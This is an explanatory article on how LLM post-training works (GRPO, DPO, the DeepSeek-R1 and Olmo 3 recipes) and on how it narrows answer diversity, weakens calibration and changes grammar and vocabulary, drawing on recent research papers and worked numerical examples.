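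The next table compares this with a simpler version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Right answers in the group | GRPO, right answer | GRPO, wrong answer | Mean only, right answer | Mean only, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 of 64 | +7.94 | −0.13 | +0.98 | −0.02 |
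| 4 of 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

When the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. When nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, which helps explain why developers sample many answers per prompt.

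DeepSeek's first use of GRPO still relied on a trained reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 64 answers to each question, with questions taken from a pool of about 144,000. Training raised its score on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Scores also rose on Chinese mathematics tests, although the reinforcement learning used only questions related to the two English sets.

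*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then applied GRPO with rule-based rewards directly to a base model, without any SFT. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. The rewards covered correct answers and a basic format, so training did little to encourage clear writing. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, the second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples, and only the last stage used learned preference rewards.

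### Olmo 3 from base model to chat model

Olmo 3, from November 2025, combines most of these methods. Ettinger and colleagues published the training data, along with the code and intermediate models for every stage. They trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and turned them into three lines of models. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

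| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 2.3 million examples with reasoning | about 2.2 million examples without reasoning |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs (7B) or 200,000 (32B) | 260,000 pairs (7B) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 172,000 prompts |

Pretraining and the other base-model stages of the 32B model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training the first Think version took about nine more days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

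#### Supervised fine-tuning for Think

Two other reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning traces in the SFT data. QwQ-32B generated most of the mathematics, code and science examples, and R1 generated most of the chat and safety examples. A third of the data consists of mathematics prompts from one public collection, many repeated with different answers. The prompts include real conversations between users and chatbots, but people wrote few of the answers.

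The developers ran tests on much of the code and checked whether answers followed explicit instructions. They also removed traces that were very repetitive, contained many Chinese characters or mentioned other model developers. Such filters remove the most obvious signs of the teacher models, but the model being trained still learns to imitate their prose.

SFT brought the largest gain on mathematics. The 32B base model solved 43.8% of MATH problems, and the SFT version solved 95.6%. Unlike the base-model test, the chat-model test allows very long reasoning, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data.

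#### Preference pairs without raters

For the DPO stage, the developers had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answer to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model, write the rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer would usually be better, rather than having a person or a model judge each pair. This approach, called delta learning, relies more on the difference in quality between the two answers than on the quality of the better one.

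An experiment on a 7B development model supports this. The model averaged 70.3 on a set of tests after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, probably because those answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. Using DPO instead, with the same answers paired with the weaker ones, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues also changed the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so small changes add up in long answers. If each token becomes 1% more likely, the answer's log-probability rises by about 1 over 100 tokens and by about 10 over 1,000. Olmo 3's version divides each answer's term by the number of tokens in the answer.

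#### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning for Think uses about 30,000 prompts with precise instructions (such as limits on length or wording), 30,000 mathematics problems, 23,000 coding tasks and 21,000 general chat prompts. Programs check the answers to the first three kinds. Qwen3 32B scores each chat answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. About a fifth of the prompts therefore use AI feedback rather than a verifiable reward.

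The algorithm is a modified GRPO. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it replaces groups in which every answer got the same reward. It also weights all tokens in a batch equally. The original GRPO averages over each answer first, so each token in a wrong answer is penalized less when the answer is long.

Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty to let the policy change more freely, and report that this did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. In the 7B model, the KL divergence from the reference model grew gradually throughout the run. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many GRPO implementations drop the penalty, although DeepSeek's original version included it.

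Their own benchmark results are more mixed. Olmo 3.1 Think is the same 32B model after about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to ordinary requests, correcting for the length of the answers.

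| 32B model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| Think, after DPO | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 85.2 | 78.6 |
| Think 3.0, after RL | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 85.4 | 74.2 |
| Think 3.1, after longer RL | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 3.1, after SFT | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 79.0 | 42.2 |
| Instruct 3.1, after DPO | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 81.9 | 69.7 |
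| Instruct 3.1, after RL | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 80.9 | 59.8 |

DPO produced the largest gains on AlpacaEval, and reinforcement learning then reversed some or all of them while improving mathematics and instruction following. For Think, the longer run returned the AlpacaEval score to its level after SFT. The missing KL penalty or the mix of rewards may have contributed, but the experiments did not test them separately. In a smaller run, training only on precise instructions lowered AlpacaEval scores, and adding the other kinds of prompts, including chat prompts scored by an AI judge, prevented this.

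On the 7B model, reinforcement learning worked best after DPO. In single runs, the average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both.

#### Instruct and the control of length

Olmo 3's developers made the Instruct model by taking the Think model after SFT and fine-tuning it again on direct answers. In a test on a 7B version, this raised the average score by 3.3 points compared with starting from the base model, and the answers contained no leftover reasoning. A chat model that never shows its reasoning may therefore have learned from millions of reasoning traces.

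The preference data for Instruct combine delta-learning pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. At first, the judged pairs worked no better than the data for OLMo 2, probably because strong models had written nearly all the answers, so the better and worse ones hardly differed. The developers then added answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which helped.

In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be the longer one. In a fifth of the pairs, it was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected answer. For chat and for conversations with several turns, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. At this stage, the model trained on the filtered pairs scored somewhat lower on mathematics tests, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred its shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, it also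 had the better scores.

#### RL-Zero

The RL-Zero models skip both SFT and DPO. The mathematics version was trained on 13,300 problems, and its AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps, then slowly. Simple prompts worked much better than the usual markers for reasoning, which the base model had rarely seen.

Reinforcement learning can improve a base model's scores even with meaningless rewards if the model has already seen the test questions, because training brings out memorised answers. To check for this, Ettinger and colleagues rewarded answers at random. Scores did not improve, which suggests that the gains from real rewards were not due to leaked questions. But the base model had already seen other models' reasoning traces in midtraining. An early version trained on too few of these traces did not learn to write longer reasoning or to check its own answers. RL-Zero therefore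 shows what reinforcement learning adds to a base model that has already learned some reasoning from other models' output.

### What other developers disclose

Few developers document their models this fully. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the order of its training stages and the approximate amounts of training data, but not the data itself.

Companies that keep their weights private generally disclose less about training and more about the behaviour they want. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should act. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers. These documents do not specify the prompts, the reward models or how much each reward counts. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits,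 but not how much of each the company used. Companies sometimes disclose more after a failure. OpenAI, for example, revealed that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been part of the reward for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

The share of feedback that comes from people is therefore known only for some open recipes, where it can be close to zero. No human rater chose between the answers in Olmo 3's preference pairs, and programs or a language model scored its answers in reinforcement learning. People did write many of the prompts, design the checks and try out candidate models before release. *Rufus-Air* used no new human annotation. Its preference stage took prompts from a public set of human comparisons but ignored the human choices, and an existing open reward model scored the answers. Human preferences can still influence such a model through the data used to train the reward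 model or the language model that judges answers.

There seems to be no public figure for the leading private models. Companies still buy human comparisons, at the prices Lambert describes, and those with widely used products can also collect ratings from users. But even a large number of human judgements could be a small part of the total, since a reward model or an AI judge can score millions of answers during training.

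## The loss of variety in the answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how alike a chat model's answers can be. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, the model gave the same one each time, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution.

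### Wording, meaning and token probabilities

Answers can differ in wording but have almost the same meaning, as "The sun is bigger" and "Of the two, the sun is larger" do. Researchers measure variety of wording by counting the different sequences of one to five words in a set of answers and comparing the count with the number expected for that much text. To measure variety of meaning, they use an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the lists is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they have nothing in common.

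The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of different answers:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of answers. If the answers fall into clearly separate groups, λᵢ is the share of answers in group i. A set of 16 answers scores 1 if they all have the same meaning, 16 if they are all unrelated, and 1.75 if 12 tell one story and 4 tell another.

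The variety in a model's token probabilities is measured as the entropy of its next-token distribution, usually averaged over the positions in its answers. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's answers fell continuously during RLHF, but stayed higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, code and logic.

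The variety of a model's token predictions and the variety of its finished answers can change independently. A model that gives similar probabilities to several synonyms throughout an answer has high token entropy, but it may make the same point every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affected these two kinds of variety differently in a controlled series of models.

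### Olmo 3 at each stage

Because the Allen Institute released a copy of Olmo 3 from every stage of training, researchers can see where the variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three versions each of Think and Instruct, and six of RL-Zero. The comparison covers 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety.

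The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Two models had written most of Think's demonstrations, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when the developers fine-tuned it again. The broader data probably caused much of this recovery, but the second round of training may also have contributed. Think and Instruct ended up with about the same variety.

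The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 out of 16 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished chat models. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it was 1.3. Variety of wording, however, held steady or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In comparisons judged by a language model, both chat models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

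Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature for every model, which was lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. The lower temperature makes the base model's text less varied, so the comparison probably understates the loss of variety in meaning. It may also have made the base model repeat itself and so inflated the measured gain in variety of wording.

Think lost the most variety on questions where people disagree or often hold misconceptions. It lost 78% on PRISM, the data set of conversations about contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. Its answers on PRISM still contradicted each other more often than they implied each other. The measurements cannot show whether the model was expressing several points of view or was merely inconsistent.

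To test whether written reasoning had narrowed the Think models' answers, the researchers made the models skip it. The answers became hardly more varied, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tests. The narrowing therefore lies in the models' weights, and users cannot undo it by switching the reasoning off.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but gained much less in quality. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and its stories were no better than the base model's. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. The version trained to follow precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the versions trained on code kept 88%.

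### RLHF compared with SFT

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found the loss at a different stage, RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF using PPO, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning, although GPT-4 judged them to be better. A test for contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference between the two models.

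The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it had acquired a style it used regardless of topic. The reward model alone does not explain this, because when Kirk and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the chosen summaries were at least as varied from post to post as ordinary SFT summaries.

The comparison began with the SFT model, so it could not measure how much variety SFT had already removed. It also covered only short texts. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit single sentences better than long answers.

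### Narrow demonstrations and larger models

If the SFT demonstrations tell the same few kinds of story, a model that fits them well will too. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

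One study compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger chat models told less varied stories, whereas larger base models told more varied ones. The base result is what one might expect from models that have absorbed more of their training text. Asking a chat model for several different stories in one conversation increased the variety, but not to the level of the base models.

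Springer and colleagues found in their own training runs that the better a model predicted new examples of the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were. Adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the fine-tuning data more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

The researchers' remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each document comes with short notes on its topic, domain, action and the people or things in it. During SFT, the loss excludes the notes, so training changes how the model writes an answer to fit them but mostly preserves the range of notes it produces. The finished model writes notes first, then an answer that follows them. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary SFT model and its base model. The method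 requires adding notes to the pretraining data, so developers cannot simply apply it to an existing base model.

SFT does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can be either more or less varied than the target data, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases. This fits the narrow-data explanation, because a model that matches the variety of its demonstrations will become more varied if they are more varied than its current answers.

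### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference data adds another source of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when a less usual answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias. Since a base model learns to predict a huge amount of human text, the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how typical the answer is. *Verbalized Sampling* therefore writes the reward as

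r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The best RLHF policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). Substituting the reward gives

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) ln π_ref(y|x))

The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The last factor is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

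π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the middle term is the same for each, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose four such answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, γ is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. Dividing each cube by this sum gives the new probabilities. The last column uses α = 0.45.

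| | Reference model | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.946 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.053 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Answer D | 0.10 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | 1.28 | 0.31 |

If raters slightly prefer the usual joke, the trained model may rarely tell any other, even though the others are equally good. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model would only learn the raters' bias more accurately.

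To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5. These values can't be put directly into the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. A more typical answer may also be clearer, which would justify some of the preference for it.

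*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes together with their probabilities. The most typical response to such a request is a varied list, so a model that favours typical responses will produce one. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary requests, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

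The stated probabilities may contribute little to this. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all possible answers worked about as well. On a set of simple questions, with up to 1,000 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 94.1% with this simple request and 92.0% with the original wording of verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage was 96.5% and 95.0%, respectively.

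### A training target with few peaks

Reinforcement learning can call for a narrow range of answers even if the reward is free of bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing two answers under the best possible policy. The scaling factor Z cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

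Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.001, a reportedly common value, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, so it practically never produces an answer that scored nearly as well.

Rewards from checking programs avoid this problem, because all correct answers usually get the same score. The last factor is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 45% of the time and by an unusual one 3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a small β, training removes the wrong answers, and the two methods rise to 94% and 6%. The unusual method is still 15 times rarer than the standard one. If the reference model already strongly favors one correct answer, the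 target does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, for a flexible model, the loss of variety depends more on the shape of the target distribution than on the direction in which reinforcement learning minimises KL divergence. The rewards, the reference probabilities and β determine that shape. The direction is a common explanation for the loss because it allows a policy to leave answers out, but they argue that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks in either direction. They also found that reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target but does not necessarily make it more varied.

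Their remedy is to change the reward. Among the answers above a chosen score, the program takes the one that the reference model finds most likely, called z, and gives every other answer y in the group the reward

r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

The extra reward exactly offsets the rarer answer's disadvantage. In the example, with β = 0.1, the unusual method gets an extra 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, and the best policy then uses both methods equally often. In tests with language models and with models that design molecules, adding this reward increased variety without reducing quality.

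The formula describes a perfectly trained policy, and real training can behave differently. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the varied reference model, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, variety fell further and the summaries got worse. The formula also doesn't describe training without a KL penalty, as in Olmo 3, where the objective doesn't favour any particular spread of probability across equally good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising the average reward can itself push a policy onto a few outcomes, even when others are about as good.

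### Fewer answers or fewer bad answers

Some of the base model's variety is not worth keeping. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that most of the apparent loss comes from two harmless changes. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and it gathers into one longer answer the points that a base model would spread over several.

One study compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the average similarity between answers, measured by shared words, was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were eleven times as long, and GPT-4's average rating of their helpfulness was 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's. Most of the base model's answers took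 one side, while most of the chat model's presented both.

Lake and colleagues also looked for information in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's answer. When a base model's answer contained a lot of new information, GPT-4 usually rated that answer unhelpful. The researchers describe the overall change as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers a range of reasonable views.

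The merged answer may well be better for someone who asks once, but a thousand people who ask the same question will read much the same text, with the same selection of views. Merging cannot explain the loss of variety in stories, because one story cannot contain the plots of several others.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to test whether the base model's extra variety came entirely from mistakes. They measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If mistakes accounted for all the extra variety, the base model's correct answers would be no more varied than a chat model's.

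| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety of meaning had come from wrong programs. On the mathematics tests, more than half the loss came from correct answers becoming less varied. The HumanEval figure may also leave out some loss of variety among correct programs, because a separate comparison found that Think's correct programs had similar structures.

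Lake and colleagues are therefore right about some tasks and largely wrong about others. The split doesn't cover stories or contested questions, where no program can mark an answer as correct. The judge strongly preferred the chat models' stories, which shows that quality improved there too, but not that the missing stories were bad.

### Repeated attempts

The loss of variety matters when a user can try many times and recognise a success, for example by running a program against tests. For such tasks, researchers report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts does.

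Suppose a base model solves each of two tasks 30% of the time, while its chat version always solves one and never solves the other. The chat model's pass@1, its average success rate with one attempt per task, is 50%, and the base model's is 30%. With two attempts, the base model's rate rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and with ten it rises to 97%. The chat model's rate stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

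*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as shopping on a simulated website or calling software functions over several turns. The paper compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions, giving each model up to 128 attempts per task. The post-trained models usually did better on one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them in most settings. The table shows the shopping results for Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models.

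| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model more reliable on a quarter of the tasks but put nearly a third more out of its reach. The larger the Gemma model, the fewer attempts its base version needed to catch up with the post-trained version on these tasks. The 31-billion-parameter base model needed about three attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter one needed more than 128.

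To summarise the change in one number, Oh and colleagues first calculate how much a model gains from extra attempts:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)], summed over k from 1 to K − 1

The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's S. In the two-task example with K = 3, the base model's pass rates are 0.30, 0.51 and 0.657 for one, two and three attempts. Its S is therefore (0.357 + 0.147)/(2 × 0.70) = 0.36. The chat model's pass rate doesn't rise with extra attempts, so its S is 0 and the tax is 0.36. Measured with 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

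The base models used a simple system prompt and software that accepted tool calls in looser formats, which raised their average pass@32 on one test from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models did worse with this setup, so they used each test's standard one, with their thinking mode off. The comparison shows what a base model can do with suitable support, but not that a user could get more tasks solved by swapping one model for the other.

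The entropy of token probabilities alone does not seem to determine how much repeated attempts help. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three versions of a model after increasing amounts of SFT, using a set of competition mathematics problems. Moderate fine-tuning lowered token entropy from 0.281 to 0.184, yet pass@1 rose from 9.7% to 15.2% and the additional gain from repeated attempts grew from 13.7 to 15.3 points. Much longer fine-tuning lowered entropy to 0.024 and reduced that gain to 11.2 points, while pass@1 rose only to 15.8%.

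A user who can't tell which answer is right can still take the most common of several. This too works best when the attempts differ. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers improved accuracy by 24% for Olmo 3's base model but by only 0.4% for Think, which was already at 93% and gave nearly the same answer every time. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model's results worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tested for.

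Some of the loss is avoidable. Oh and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning, raising it for tasks the model kept failing and lowering it for those it had mastered. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, ordinary PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter chat model's pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. With the adjusted temperatures, pass@1 rose to 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%.

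### Confidence and calibration

When a model's probability gathers on one answer, the model also becomes more confident in that answer, whether or not it is right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort N answers into groups by confidence and average the differences between confidence and accuracy:

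ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 65% of them right, and answers another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

Pretraining encourages calibration, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not encourage calibration. If the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, a model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.70. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, which maximises accuracy but puts all the probability on an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

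OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration became worse during post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF harm their calibration even when accuracy improves. Many tests also score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers a reason to train models that guess.

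*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that calibration error on factual questions rose after post-training from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. The base models in the study made high-confidence errors on only 38 to 104 of 22,267 questions. After post-training, the models gave many more wrong answers a probability of at least 0.95. These confident errors were most common for subjects with moderately or rarely visited Wikipedia pages, where the base models' low probabilities had indicated that they did not know the answer.

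The training method seems to affect calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 chat model in three ways on the same data. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that later SFT can repair some of the damage to calibration. But the SFT data covered the same tasks as the tests, so ordinary demonstrations may not work as well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of poor calibration.

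The conversation format contributes too. Chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears in their own message than when it appears in the user's. The confidence a chat model states in words can be a better estimate than its token probabilities.

Step-by-step reasoning, like post-training, can make a model poorly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration by the meaning of answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. The same base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions.

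## Changes in vocabulary, grammar and layout

Chat models' answers resemble each other partly because they share habits of grammar, wording and layout. To find out how much of this style comes from post-training, researchers need to compare texts on the same subject by a person, a base model and a chat model.

### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, made this comparison across several genres, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs and transcripts of speech. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human-written English texts. They gave each model the first passage, asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested two OpenAI chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of two sizes of Llama 3. They removed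 every text for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

They then counted occurrences of 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe styles of English. The table shows each model's rate for some of these features, divided by the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 tokens | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, chat | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
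| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 5.27 | 2.61 | 1.02 |
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 2.14 | 1.51 | 0.91 |
| Joined pairs ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 0.97 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Passives that name no agent | 7.8 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.05 |

A present participial clause is built on an "-ing" verb and attached to a main clause, as in "Shutting the gate, she left." A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as "development". The following invented sentence has neither:

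"The town moved its market because the old square was falling apart, and the stallholders were disappointed."

A version in the style of a chat model might be:

"The town announced the relocation of its market, citing the deterioration of the old square and causing disappointment among stallholders."

The second version has two participial clauses, which begin with "citing" and "causing", and three nominalisations. It also omits "because", which GPT-4o used a fifth as often as people did.

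For most of these features, the Llama base model was close to the human rate and its chat version was further away. But the 70-billion-parameter base model used adjectives after a verb, as in "the horse is big", 1.54 times as often as people did. The chat models also differed in their use of contractions, which GPT-4o avoided and Llama's chat version used more than people did. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can measure how much of its style post-training added. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

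Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human passages from each model's, using only the 66 features. A classifier that adds up weighted features was right about 75% of the time for the Llama base models and 90% to 97% of the time for the chat models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can use combinations of features, was right about 90% of the time or more, even for the base models. Base models therefore also write differently from humans, but the differences are harder to detect one feature at a time.

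### Overused words

The same texts show a change in vocabulary. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. The chat version of Llama 3 70B used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. The words the base models overused most look like accidents. "Deborah" tops the list for the smaller base model, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times.

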